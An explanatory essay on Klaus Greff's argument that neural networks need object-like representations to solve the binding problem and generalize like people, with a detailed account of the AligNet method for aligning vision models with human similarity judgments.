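# Klaus Greff on object-like representations and human-like generalization

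## Greff's claim and the binding problem behind it

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units. Training adjusts the strength of the connections between them until the network does well on a set of examples. Researchers have long argued over how well such networks handle cases unlike those examples. Klaus Greff, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, holds that they generalize less well than people because they do not represent the world as separate objects that they can recombine. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) give the fullest statement of this view in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*. They trace the shortfall to a single cause, the binding problem, which is a network's inability to combine the information spread across it flexibly and as the context requires. They want to solve it by building the right features into neural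 networks, and they reject coupling a network to a separate program that manipulates symbols.

Greff wrote his doctorate at the Università della Svizzera italiana in Lugano under Jürgen Schmidhuber. Schmidhuber co-invented the LSTM, a neural network with a form of memory that was for years the standard tool for speech and text. Greff's early papers with Schmidhuber's group were about the LSTM and training very deep networks, and he began working on objects during the same period. By 2020 he had joined Google's Brain team in Berlin but had not yet finished his thesis. Google merged Brain with DeepMind in 2023, and his papers since then list Google DeepMind as his employer.

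Greff's entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Klaus Greff*, lists no paper without co-authors, so most of the claims below belong to several people jointly. The earliest comes from *Binding via Reconstruction Clustering* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2015), which argued that researchers had neglected the binding problem and proposed a way of sorting an image's pixels into objects. *A Perspective on Objects and Systematic Generalization in Model-Based RL* (van Steenkiste, Greff and Schmidhuber, 2019), a short workshop paper, maintained that objects "do not simply emerge" in neural networks. Greff gave a talk alone, *What are Objects*, in 2020. The long paper on the binding problem followed that year and divides the problem into forming objects, keeping them separate and putting them to use. Greff's thesis, *Towards Unsupervised Multi-Object Perception in Neural Networks*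 (2022), repeats the claim almost word for word. Its chapter on the binding problem comes from the 2020 paper, to which Greff notes that he and Sjoerd van Steenkiste both contributed substantially.

The most recent entry, *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025), announced the publication in *Nature* of a method that takes another route to better generalization. The method gives image networks the structure of human similarity judgments. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) first described it in a preprint, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*.

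### Four basic ideas

A *distributed representation* is a pattern of activity over many units, each of which helps represent many things. Computer screens produce colour this way. Every pixel has a red, a green and a blue light. Red and green together make yellow, and the red light also contributes to orange, pink and white. With 256 levels of brightness each, the three lights can produce almost 17 million colours, whereas a *local* representation would need a separate light for each colour. Distributed representations likewise let networks represent many things with relatively few units. More important to Greff, a network can reuse a unit that already represents a property when that property appears in something new.

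*Compositionality* is the property that a whole is understood from its parts and the way they are put together. "The dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" contain the same words, but anyone who knows the words and the grammar can tell who chased whom, which they couldn't tell from an unordered list of the words.

*Systematic generalization* means handling new combinations of familiar parts in a predictable way. Someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" can also understand "brown cat" without needing an example.

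An *inductive bias* is a built-in feature of a network or its training that favours some solutions over others. For example, someone who uses a ruler to fit a line to scattered dots will draw a straight line however the dots are arranged, even though infinitely many curves would fit as well or better. Similarly, a convolutional network, long the usual type for images, applies the same small pattern detectors at every position in the picture, which favours solutions that detect an edge the same way wherever it appears.

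Greff and his co-authors argue that people generalize systematically because their understanding is compositional, with objects as the parts. Neural networks use distributed representations, which are rich but tend to blend when several objects are present, so the networks need an inductive bias that keeps the objects separate.

### The red apple and the green pear

Greff and colleagues use fruit to illustrate how the features of different objects run together, and four units are enough to reproduce the problem. One unit stands for red, one for green, one for apple and one for pear. Each unit is 1 when on and 0 when off.

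| What the network sees | red | green | apple | pear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a red apple | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a green pear | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a green apple | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a red pear | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a red apple and a green pear | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a green apple and a red pear | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each fruit on its own has a distinct code, but the two scenes with two fruits share one. This is true whether the units merely switch on or add up their inputs, because the columns have the same totals for both scenes. Later layers of the network that read only these four units cannot be trained to identify which fruit is red, because the units don't preserve that information. The neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg called this the "superposition catastrophe".

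One remedy is to give each object a *slot*, a separate portion of the network's memory in the same format as the other slots. With two slots of four units each, the first scene becomes 1,0,1,0 in one slot and 0,1,0,1 in the other. The second becomes 0,1,1,0 and 1,0,0,1. The order of the slots carries no meaning, and swapping them doesn't turn one scene into the other. Two red apples can also be represented, with 1,0,1,0 in both slots.

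The slots' shared format matters as much as their separation. Because the first unit means red in every slot, the network can apply the same test for redness to all of them and compare two objects property by property. Van Steenkiste and colleagues point out that a network could also avoid the confusion by using different features for each object, but then it would have no common terms for comparing them, and what it learned about one would not carry over to the next.

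Another apparent remedy is to have a unit for every combination, such as one for "red apple" and one for "red pear". This distinguishes the two scenes but requires many more units. Ten colours and ten shapes need 100 combination units, compared with 20 when colours and shapes have their own units, or 40 for two slots of 20. Adding ten sizes raises the number of combination units to 1,000, while a slot grows only to 30. In general, *k* properties with *n* values each require *n* to the power *k* combination units but only *n* times *k* separate ones.

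The combination code's failure to show what objects have in common is a more serious problem than the number of units it needs. In the four-unit code, a red apple and a red pear share the active unit for red. In the combination code they share no active units, just like a red apple and a green pear, so nothing in the code shows that both are red. A network that had learned from apples that red fruit is ripe would have to learn this again for pears. Greff and colleagues made the same point in 2015 with squares and triangles at the top or bottom of a picture. If "top" and "bottom" have their own units, those units can represent the position of a circle the first time one appears. Greff adds in the thesis that a brain using the combination code would have to recruit a new cell as soon as it met a new kind of object, with all of the cell's connections already set correctly, which he considers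 impossible.

The arithmetic assumes that each unit stands for a single property, so it does not cover every possible network. The 2015 paper cites an objection on this ground from Randall O'Reilly and Richard Busby, who proposed in 2002 that units with broader, overlapping responses could avoid the problem. In the fruit example, a fifth unit that comes on for red apples and for green pears would distinguish the two scenes, because it would be on in the first and off in the second. Greff and colleagues also granted that a recurrent network, one that feeds its own activity back into itself, can in principle learn some way round the difficulty. In 2020 they replied that such schemes may separate objects, but that they had found none that also convincingly met all their other requirements, such as a common format. They cited experiments in which recurrent networks trained to remember several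 objects fell back on local codes. The superposition example shows why binding is hard for one natural kind of code but leaves open whether training can find a better one, so the case rests mainly on what networks learn in practice.

### Sorting pixels into objects

Image recognition made great progress without solving this basic problem, and Greff and colleagues offered two explanations in 2015. First, most test sets contained one object at a time, or one speaker with little background noise, so there was nothing to keep apart. Second, convolutional networks avoid part of the difficulty, because a detector that covers only one part of the picture is unaffected by objects in another. This requires a copy of every detector at every position, which seemed reasonable to them for edges but wasteful for something as specialized as a dog's face.

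A network that uses slots needs a way to determine what goes into each one. Reconstruction clustering, the 2015 method, defines an object as a group of pixels that help to predict one another and carry no information about pixels outside the group. For example, a square's missing corner can be predicted from the rest of the square, but not from a triangle elsewhere in the picture. Greff and his colleagues measured this predictability by training a denoising autoencoder, a network that compresses an image with added noise and rebuilds it without the noise. They then took pictures with several objects, set a number of groups, assigned the pixels to groups at random, and alternated between two steps.

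1. The autoencoder receives each group's share of the picture and rebuilds an image from it.
2. Each pixel moves towards the groups whose rebuilt images predicted it best. If one of two groups gave a white pixel a probability of 0.9 of being white and the other gave it 0.3, the first receives 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or three quarters, of that pixel.

The grouping usually settled within five to ten rounds. It was scored on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the true objects and 0 is the level expected by chance. It scored above 0.8 on four of six sets of artificial black-and-white images, about 0.65 on pictures of three handwritten digits, and 0.55 on pictures of a digit combined with a shape. An autoencoder trained only on digits also separated some letters and circles, which were not in its training data, but it made mistakes on others and seemed to group pixels mainly by how close together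 they were.

These results support the claim only at a small scale and with considerable help. In the main experiments, the autoencoder trained on pictures of single objects, so the objects were already separated for it. When it trained on pictures with several objects instead, the best score fell from 0.93 to 0.78 for simple shapes and from 0.55 to 0.26 for the digit with a shape. Greff's thesis develops the idea in three more methods, the last of which learns from semi-realistic computer-generated scenes without such help. Even there, he claims only that the resulting representations assist "certain kinds of systematic generalization".

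### A term from neuroscience

The phrase "binding problem" predates Greff's work. Frank Rosenblatt, who built one of the first neural networks, described a simple form of the difficulty in 1961, and Peter Milner and von der Malsburg took it up in theories of the brain in 1974 and 1981. People can see a red square beside a blue triangle without mixing up the colours, and nobody can yet fully explain how the brain does this. Neuroscientists call this gap in their understanding the binding problem. One hypothesis is that the cells for "red" and "square" fire in step with each other and out of step with those for "blue" and "triangle". Greff calls this hypothesis elegant and notes that researchers still dispute how far the brain relies on such timing.

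Greff and colleagues also use the term "binding problem" for a limitation of artificial networks. Researchers don't doubt that brains bind and ask only how they do it, but the claim that networks cannot bind applies to the networks of a given time, and experiments can overturn it. It would count heavily against the claim if an ordinary network, with no special provision for objects, learned to keep objects apart and recombine them as people do.

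## The 2020 argument for object representations in neural networks

Greff and colleagues connect the binding problem to human-like generalization in four steps.

1. People generalize far beyond their direct experience because they think in separate, symbol-like entities that they can recombine.
2. Neural networks generalize less well, and the ways in which they fail suggest that they do not acquire such entities as a by-product of ordinary training.
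3. The underlying cause is the binding problem. A network's design and the strengths of its connections largely determine where information goes. Both stay fixed after training, so the network cannot regroup information to suit a new situation.
4. The remedy is to build in a small set of inductive biases that allow symbol-like entities to form, and to leave as much as possible of the rest to learning.

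A symbol in this sense is something like the *x* in algebra, which keeps its identity wherever it appears and can be used in new equations. Greff and colleagues want entities that are as independent as symbols but keep the rich distributed content of a neural network. They call these *object representations*, a term that covers spoken words, categories, behaviours and goals as well as physical things.

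The claim about people is based on psychology. Five-month-old infants appear to understand that an object still exists when they cannot see it, and by eighteen months children use gestures to stand for objects and events. Greff and colleagues consider symbolic thought the best explanation of how people progress from these early abilities to reasoning about atoms and galaxies. Even if they are right about people, a machine might achieve similar generalization in another way, so the argument depends heavily on the evidence about networks.

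### The failures of the time

That evidence dates from 2020 and earlier. Image classifiers of the period relied more on texture than on shape. People have more trouble than these networks did recognizing a picture that has been scrambled so that small patches survive but the overall arrangement does not.

Networks also failed to adapt to small changes in Breakout, a video game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Networks that had learned the game failed when experimenters shifted the paddle slightly or added a wall in the middle of the screen. A person who sees the paddle, the ball and the bricks as separate objects has little to relearn.

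Greff and colleagues also mention language networks that applied grammar rules inconsistently, and image networks that struggled to tell whether two shapes were the same. They conclude that networks learn mostly surface statistics, such as which textures go with which labels. Some researchers had found units in image networks that seemed to respond to whole objects, but Greff and colleagues, quoting later work, describe such a unit as "a texture detector highly correlated with an object".

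### Forming, separating and combining objects

They divide the binding problem into segregation, representation and composition.

*Segregation* means forming objects out of raw input. The paper's example is a photograph of two camouflaged leaf-tailed geckos on a branch. The larger gecko and the branch are partly hidden, so each appears as disconnected patches. A viewer who has never seen the species still sees two animals and a branch. Labeling each pixel "gecko" or "not gecko" would not be enough, because it would not separate one gecko from the other.

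*Representation* means keeping the objects separate inside the network, in a common format. Greff and colleagues show a picture of five unfamiliar objects, and viewers can describe the shape, colour and material of each one and notice that the blue object has the same shape as a green one at the back. The network must also keep track of each object over time. A fairy-tale prince who turns into a frog is still the prince, so his identity can't depend on his looks. Identity also matters for learning. The owner of a three-legged dog sees it every day without concluding that dogs usually have three legs, because all those sightings are of the same dog.

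*Composition* means relating objects to one another to draw new conclusions. In the example, one weighing shows that a circle is heavier than a square, and another shows that a star is heavier than the circle, so the star must be heavier than the square, although nobody has weighed them together. A network that represents the relation "heavier than" separately from the objects can apply it to any pair, including objects it has never compared.

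Different relations support different inferences. If A is the same as B, then B is the same as A, but "heavier than" can't be reversed this way. In 1971, the psychologist Murray Sidman worked with a boy who could name pictures and match spoken words to them but could not read. Once the boy had learned to match spoken words to written ones, he could also read the written words aloud and match them to the pictures, without being taught to do either. Greff and colleagues want networks to derive untaught relations in the same way.

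Greff and his coauthors think graph neural networks are promising for composition. These networks treat objects as points in a graph and pass information along the links between them. Many of them needed someone to supply the links, and finding the right links for each situation remained difficult.

### Slots, timing and tensor products

Researchers had proposed several ways to keep objects separate in a network. Slots are the simplest, but if they are identical, nothing determines which object goes into which slot, and all of them could end up with the same object. A network can assign slots by location, but then an object may change slots when it moves. It can also assign them by category, but then it cannot represent two objects of the same kind. Slots that aren't tied to location or category are the most general, but they have to compete for their contents.

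Timing codes use one set of units for all objects and are based on the hypothesis that brain cells representing the same object fire in step. Standard training methods don't work on units that fire in pulses, so some researchers replaced the pulses with complex numbers, whose size gives a unit's activity and whose angle gives its group. Two red objects are still hard to represent, because the single unit for red would have to belong to both groups at once.

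A *tensor product representation* gives each object a second list of numbers, called its role. It multiplies every number in the object's code by every number in its role, then adds the resulting tables for all the objects. For example, suppose an apple and a pear are represented in the four-unit fruit code (red, green, apple, pear), and the apple has the role (1, 1) and the pear has the role (1, −1). The first column of the total is the sum of the two fruit codes, and the second is the apple's code minus the pear's.

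| Scene | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| a red apple and a green pear | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |
| a green apple and a red pear | 1, 1, 1, 1 | −1, 1, 1, −1 |

The second column distinguishes the scenes that the first leaves ambiguous. Adding the columns and halving the result gives the apple, and subtracting the second from the first and halving gives the pear. With the roles (1, 0) and (0, 1), the two columns would be two slots. Other roles can also carry information about structure or about uncertainty in the grouping, but extracting each object then takes an extra step. Greff and colleagues consider slots the easiest of these schemes to add to existing networks, and the others suited to more sophisticated uses.

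### What counts as an object

All of this presupposes some idea of what an object is. In the abstract of his July 2020 workshop talk, *What are Objects*, Greff observed that many researchers were sure of the value of objects but that there was still no general definition of one. He proposed to challenge some common intuitions and to draw on findings about human perception. *What is an object?* (Higgins, 2020), presented at another workshop that December, offered a definition based on ideas from physics.

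Greff and colleagues define an object by its role in thinking, as a self-contained unit that can be reused in other contexts. As in the 2015 method, the test is whether its parts predict one another but not their surroundings. They illustrate this with three balloons in front of a forest. A viewer can guess the hidden part of a partly covered balloon from the part that shows, but would have no reason to suspect a fully covered balloon and would fill the gap with more forest. A balloon combined with the patch of forest behind it would make a poor object, because that combination is unlikely to occur anywhere else.

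An object's independence from its surroundings is a matter of degree. Cars usually stand on streets, so a street helps to predict a car. Greff says in his thesis that a good system should learn such regularities and still be able to pick out a car floating in space.

Predictability also allows several valid ways to divide a scene, and the task determines which is useful. Someone moving a stack of chairs to another room does best to treat the stack as one object. Someone counting the chairs needs to separate them, and someone repairing a chair needs to consider its parts. A page of text can contain more than 3,000 letters, as well as words, lines and sentences, and no system could usefully represent them all at once. Greff and colleagues therefore think that labelled examples cannot teach a network what an object is, and that it has to learn this mostly without labels and then let the task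 guide how it divides a scene.

The definition works best for things that people can perceive. It applies easily to sound, where one voice in a crowded room is an object, and to touch, where a writer can feel the pen as distinct from the paper. It is much less clear what it would mean for the parts of "capitalism" to predict one another, and Greff and colleagues leave the origin of such concepts to future research. They still assume that the same mechanisms serve objects at every level of abstraction. This breadth suits their aim of explaining reasoning as well as vision, but it makes the theory harder to test, because if any reusable unit counts as an object, almost any network that generalizes well could be said to have objects.

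### Hybrid systems and core ingredients

Symbolic AI, the older approach in which programmers write the symbols and rules by hand, generalizes systematically by design. A rule for "heavier than" applies to any symbols the program puts into it. But symbolic AI copes badly with noisy input and takes a great deal of human work. Hybrid systems try to combine the strengths of symbolic AI and neural networks. In a common version, a neural network turns an image into symbols and a symbolic program reasons about them.

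Greff and colleagues reject this division because they expect a single network to require less engineering for each task and to let perception and reasoning adjust to each other during learning. They add that the brain manipulates symbols without any explicitly symbolic part. The brain's example shows that such a system is possible, but a hybrid might still be easier to build.

Their better argument against hybrids of neural perception and symbolic reasoning is that reasoning sometimes has to change the units that perception supplies. Readers of the sentence "The old man the boat" usually take "the old man" as a unit, find that the sentence then has no verb, and start again with "the old" as the subject and "man" as the verb. A hybrid that only passes finished symbols from perception to reasoning cannot do this. The argument is weaker against hybrids whose reasoning part can send information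 back.

Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) are closer to Greff's position. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* proposes "core ingredients" of human intelligence. Two are present early in life: intuitive physics, which includes simple object concepts that let infants track things and discount impossible movements, and intuitive psychology, which includes the understanding that other people have goals and beliefs. Compositionality and learning-to-learn, the use of earlier learning to speed up later learning, help people build rich models of the world from little experience. Neural networks have a supporting role, drawing conclusions from these models quickly.

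Greff and colleagues agree with Lake and colleagues that objects and compositionality are important, but they want neural networks to implement the models themselves. Greff and colleagues would also rather have networks learn physics and psychology, and they see one shared problem, binding, whereas Lake and colleagues see several ingredients. The difference is partly one of emphasis, because Greff and colleagues accept that specialized biases may help and leave open whether a system needs some built-in grasp of causality or three-dimensional space. Lake and colleagues' proposal had met with similar disagreement. Replying to commentators, its coauthors Tenenbaum and Gershman wrote with their colleagues that many of them found the ingredients helpful but disputed their origin, including how much is innate.

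### Scaling and the exception for language

A third alternative is to make existing kinds of network much larger and train them on much more data. By 2020, this approach had produced OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, which could pick up some new tasks from instructions or a few examples. Greff and colleagues accept these models as "evidence for the possibility that human-level generalization may be achieved by scaling", but they "remain pessimistic" about similar results in less structured domains, such as learning from raw perceptual data.

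The exception makes sense within their theory. Text reaches a language model as words and pieces of words, so human writers have already done much of the segregation, whereas a photograph is a grid of pixels with no marked boundaries. But if a language model can learn to relate words systematically just by being made larger, composition may not need built-in structure either, and the case for such structure then rests mainly on segregation. Greff's thesis fits this narrower reading, since in 2022 he called segregation the most neglected and most important part of the problem.

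### A weaker and a stronger claim

The argument contains two claims that need different evidence. The weaker claim is that a network with object structure generalizes more systematically than a similar network without it. The stronger claim is that such structure will not emerge from scale alone. Greff and colleagues vary in how firmly they make the stronger claim. They call it "unlikely" that object representations will emerge just from larger models or more data, but also write that the lack of a binding mechanism "precludes" the building blocks of compositional understanding.

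The Breakout result gives some support to the weaker claim. Van Steenkiste and colleagues cite the same study as an example of how methods that use objects and relations can transfer skills to new situations. But the study provides little evidence about the effect of scale, because the networks that failed had trained on one version of the game, in which they could score well without treating the paddle as a separate object. An agent trained on thousands of varied games might learn to do so.

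The texture result has a similar limitation. Robert Geirhos and his colleagues, who reported it in 2019, also trained the same type of network on pictures whose textures they had replaced with those of random paintings, and that network relied more on shape. The preference for texture therefore came at least partly from the training data. The failures with language may also have depended on training, since *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) reported human-like results from a network trained on a stream of compositional tasks.

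Supporting the stronger claim would require an experiment in which the gap with people remained after increasing the size of a network and the amount and variety of its data. Neither the Breakout result nor the texture result comes from such an experiment. Greff and colleagues note that "some mitigation is possible" for failures to reuse knowledge. The clearest evidence about scaling that they discuss comes from the language models, and it suggests that the gap shrinks with scale.

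The stronger claim therefore rests mainly on theory. One argument is that information takes fixed routes through an ordinary network. Another, from van Steenkiste and colleagues, is that the upper layers of a convolutional network mix information from the whole image, so a change to one object alters the representation at every position.

These arguments apply less clearly to transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3. A transformer uses *attention*, which calculates for each input how much each part should take from every other part, so information can take different routes through the network even though the connection strengths are fixed. Greff and colleagues recognize this. They describe attention as a soft form of variable binding, the temporary assignment of particular objects to places in a structure, and say that transformers may already count as a kind of graph network.

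Transformers already have attention, which is part of the remedy Greff and colleagues recommend, and this makes their prediction harder to test. If a transformer learned to separate objects, they could credit attention, while supporters of scaling could credit size and data. The fairest test is a *vision transformer*, a general-purpose image network that splits a picture into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other. It has no part reserved for objects. If scale alone produced separate, recombinable representations of objects in such a network, the stronger claim would be wrong in the domain where Greff and colleagues were most confident of it.

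Opinion has shifted somewhat since 2020. Stanić (2024), in a doctoral thesis from Lugano, still blamed the binding problem for networks' poor generalization but listed scaling among three promising ways forward. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) concludes that it does, although Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that the binding weakens with distance and on large objects.

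## Human-aligned vision models and their link to the earlier claim

In their 2025 *Nature* paper, Muttenthaler and colleagues also ask why vision models generalize less well than people, but they look for the answer in how the models relate categories. The models capture fine similarities, such as those between breeds of dog, but often miss broad ones, such as dogs and fish both being animals. Lampinen and Greff give the example of a fox, a cat and a starfish. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models pick the cat because they rely more on superficial features such as background colour and texture.

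A vision model turns each picture into a long list of numbers, which are the picture's coordinates in a space of many dimensions. Pictures that the model treats as similar lie close together. In one ordinary image classifier, lizards lie near some plants and fruits that share their texture, colour or background. This can harm generalization, because a classifier that learns what an animal is from a single picture of a lizard might be more likely to classify a leaf as an animal than to classify a bird as one. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that ordinary training concentrates on telling close matches apart. For example, a network's score for distinguishing poodles from Dalmatians does not depend on whether both lie nearer to fish than to trucks.

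*Representational alignment* is the degree to which a model's internal similarities match those of people. In writing about AI safety, "alignment" usually refers to a model's goals instead. In *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) survey research on representational alignment in cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning. They find that these fields often duplicate one another's work and propose a common framework. Greff is one of the paper's 33 authors, who first released it in 2023. The *Nature* paper uses human similarity judgments to change models as well as to assess them.

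Muttenthaler started and led the *Nature* project. According to the contribution statement in the preprint by Muttenthaler and colleagues, Greff helped lead the project, ran experiments, made figures and helped write the paper.

### How AligNet works

The AligNet method starts from THINGS, a public dataset of 4.7 million odd-one-out choices that 12,340 people made about only 1,854 pictures. When Muttenthaler and colleagues trained networks directly on these choices, the networks overfitted and usually became worse at learning new categories from one example. AligNet avoids this in three steps.

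1. **Fit a teacher to people's choices.** The teacher is SigLIP-So400m, a network that had already learned from a very large collection of pictures with text. The researchers left it unchanged and trained only a small adapter, which converts the network's representation *x* of a picture into *Wx + b*. A penalty on *W* keeps pictures that were already close together from drifting apart. The adapter raised the teacher's agreement with people on THINGS from 44.24% to 61.7%, where disagreement among people themselves sets a ceiling of about 66.67%.
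2. **Generate new judgments.** The researchers used the teacher's representations to sort about 1.28 million pictures from ImageNet, a standard image collection, into 500 clusters. They then drew 10 million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and recorded how similar the teacher made each pair.
3. **Train students to match the teacher.** The students are other vision transformers that had already learned from labels, captions or pictures alone. A further penalty keeps their connection strengths close to the original values, so that they retain what they had learned.

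The teacher model also learns how sure people are. A separate statistical model estimates how people's choices would split on each triplet, and the adapter is trained to reproduce that split. For example, almost everyone picks the cake as the odd one out from a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, but people disagree about lemons, a telephone booth and a gazelle.

To compare a student with the teacher, AligNet turns similarities into probabilities. Each triplet contains three pairs, and picking one pair as the most similar makes the remaining picture the odd one out. If the teacher's similarities for the pairs are *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃, the probability of the first pair is

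*p*₁ = exp(*t*₁/τ) / [exp(*t*₁/τ) + exp(*t*₂/τ) + exp(*t*₃/τ)]

where exp(*t*) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *t*. The temperature τ sets how strongly differences in similarity count, and a higher τ makes the probabilities more even. The same formula turns the student's similarities into probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃. The loss for the triplet is

*L* = *p*₁ log(*p*₁/*q*₁) + *p*₂ log(*p*₂/*q*₂) + *p*₃ log(*p*₃/*q*₃)

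This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. It is largest when the student assigns a low probability to a pair to which the teacher assigns a very high one. Training averages it over many triplets and adds the penalty for changing the student's connections.

The following similarities for the fox, the cat and the starfish are invented, and both temperatures are set to 1.

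| Most similar pair | Odd one out | Teacher's similarity | Teacher's probability | Student's similarity | Student's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fox and cat | starfish | 3 | 0.787 | 1 | 0.212 |
| fox and starfish | cat | 1 | 0.107 | 2 | 0.576 |
| cat and starfish | fox | 1 | 0.107 | 1 | 0.212 |

The teacher's probability for the fox and cat pair is 20.09/(20.09 + 2.72 + 2.72), or 0.787, since exp(3) is about 20.09 and exp(1) is about 2.72. The student's most likely odd one out is the cat, as in Lampinen and Greff's example. With natural logarithms, the three terms of the loss are about 1.03, −0.18 and −0.07, for a total of 0.78.

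The loss changes with each of the student's similarities at a rate of *q* − *p*, which is −0.58 for the fox and the cat, 0.47 for the fox and the starfish and 0.11 for the cat and the starfish. Training therefore pulls the fox and the cat together and pushes the starfish away from both, mostly from the fox. Similarities of 3, 1 and 1 would bring the loss to zero, and so would 5, 3 and 3, because only the differences matter. In the actual training, the teacher's temperature was 1 and the student's was 100, so the student's similarities had to differ by 200 to match a difference of 2 in the teacher's.

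### Agreement with people

To test the students at several levels of abstraction, the researchers collected odd-one-out choices from 473 people in a new dataset called Levels. Coarse-grained triplets show pictures from three different categories, fine-grained triplets show three pictures from the same category, and class-boundary triplets show two pictures from one category and one from another. Five people judged each triplet, and a network's answer counted as correct if it matched the majority's. Random guessing would score 33.3%.

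The detailed results in the preprint by Muttenthaler and colleagues give these ranges for the seven students.

| Triplets | Before AligNet | After AligNet | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse-grained | 35.45–57.38% | 65.70–68.60% | 61.92% |
| Fine-grained | 40.75–62.92% | 58.93–62.92% | 65.92% |
| Class-boundary | 70.37–93.67% | 93.09–94.24% | 89.21% |

The main text of the *Nature* version reports slightly narrower coarse-grained ranges, 36.09–57.38% before and 65.70–68.56% after, which leave out the largest student, ViT-L. With either set of ranges, the gains were largest on the broad categories, as the diagnosis predicted.

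The students can exceed the human figure of 61.92% because it measures how often one person agrees with the majority of the other four. Suppose three of the five people always pick one picture and the other two each pick a different one. The three agree with the majority and the other two don't, so human agreement is 60%. A network that always gave the majority's answer would score 100%. A score above 61.92% therefore means a network predicts the group's answer better than a typical member does, not that it understands the categories better than people do.

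This result depended on the human data. As a control, the researchers trained students on a teacher without the adapter, and their coarse-grained scores were only 49.37–58.82%. ViT-B, a medium-sized classifier, rose from 36.10% to 56.15% with this teacher and to 67.72% with the human-fitted one. DINOv2, which was trained on unlabeled images, fell from 57.38% to 49.37% with the control teacher but rose to 68.56% with the human-fitted one.

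AligNet also brought the students' uncertainty closer to people's. On coarse-grained triplets, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and the time people took to answer was between −0.014 and 0.184 before AligNet and between 0.479 and 0.506 after it.

The Levels results also bear on whether larger networks would acquire the missing structure by themselves. Among three classifiers trained on the same pictures, the smallest scored 40.08% on coarse-grained triplets before AligNet, and the largest, with about 14 times as many connections, scored 35.45%. Size alone did not help these classifiers, although even the largest was small by current standards. Much larger models trained on pictures and text did better. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading Google model in 2025, scored 61.3% without AligNet, close to the level of agreement among people. The AligNet students scored higher, but they had learned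 specifically to predict odd-one-out choices.

### Learning and generalization

Muttenthaler and colleagues then tested whether students that agree more with people also generalize better. For one-shot learning, they left each network unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its representations, using one labelled picture per category. Accuracy improved in 32 of 40 cases across ten datasets. Some gains were large; DINOv2's accuracy on pet breeds, for example, rose 2.7-fold.

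Much of this improvement came from the teacher and the training method rather than the human judgments. Student models trained with the teacher without the adapter gained nearly as much, and fitting the teacher to human judgments added a small but statistically significant amount. This is good evidence that AligNet as a whole helps networks learn from few examples, but weaker evidence that human-like similarities are the reason.

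BREEDS, a group of four benchmarks, comes closer to the original diagnosis. It tests whether a network that has learned a broad category from some of its members recognizes others. For example, a classifier that learned "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers might have to recognize poodles and German shepherds. AligNet improved every student on all four benchmarks. Even the teacher network improved when the researchers trained it on AligNet, and some students outperformed it on one benchmark. The researchers take this as a sign that the human judgments contribute more to the BREEDS results than the teacher network does, but the inference is indirect. A network trained only on AligNet, without any earlier training, almost matched the other students on two of the benchmarks. It scored only about 27% on one-shot ImageNet, where a SigLIP student of the same size reached 56%, so human-like similarities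 could not replace ordinary training.

ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs that image networks tend to misclassify. AligNet improved every model's score on it, by up to 9.5 percentage points, but earlier training made a larger difference. In one comparison in the preprint, a plain classifier scored 11.3% and one with AligNet scored 15.2%, while CLIP, a network of similar size trained on pictures and captions, scored 50% without AligNet. SigLIP 2, a stronger successor to SigLIP, gained less from AligNet than SigLIP did, and on several variants of ImageNet it gained nothing or became worse. Better training on more varied data may therefore already supply part of what AligNet adds.

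### Comparison with the 2020 argument

In 2020, Greff and colleagues complained that networks learn "surface statistics" in place of underlying concepts. The *Nature* paper starts from a similar complaint, which the fox and the starfish illustrate, and Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested it on people. They compared a student of the human-fitted teacher with a student of the control teacher, and selected 200 pairs of pictures for which the two students' similarities differed most. Each pair showed the same kind of thing, sometimes in a different style, such as one picture in colour and one in black and white. Forty-nine people were told to ignore superficial visual features and rate how similar the pictures were in meaning. Their ratings correlated at 0.641 with the AligNet student's similarities and at −0.122 with the other student's. AligNet thus made the network less dependent on surface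 appearance, which is what Greff and colleagues had wanted from object representations.

Both papers also respond to the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued in 1988 that neural networks lack the compositional structure of thought. Someone who can think that Mary loves John can also think that John loves Mary, and Fodor and Pylyshyn held that a network has no built-in reason to show the same pattern. Greff and colleagues reuse this example to explain why a network must be able to combine the same objects in different relations. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite Fodor and Pylyshyn for the general charge that networks lack essential ingredients of human intelligence. They answer a more specific charge, from a later paper by Joshua Tenenbaum and others, that networks cannot organize concepts into hierarchies. Muttenthaler and colleagues don't test whether their student models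 can distinguish different relations between the same objects.

The two papers deal with different kinds of structure. Greff and colleagues want a network to keep the objects in one scene separate, whereas AligNet compares whole pictures, and its loss depends only on how similar the pictures are. Someone sorting pictures by content would probably place a picture of a red apple and a green pear near one of a green apple and a red pear. Training on such judgments would do little to make a student model record which fruit is red, and might even make it treat the two scenes as more alike.

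This difference can be easy to miss because both works involve hierarchies. Greff and colleagues discuss hierarchies of parts, in which a house contains a roof and walls, and a wall contains windows. The hierarchy in the *Nature* paper consists of kinds, in which a poodle is a dog and a dog is an animal. Since Greff and colleagues also count categories as objects, the fox and the cat could fall under their theory in its widest sense. But AligNet only moves pictures closer together or further apart, without giving each category a self-contained representation that the network can relate to others.

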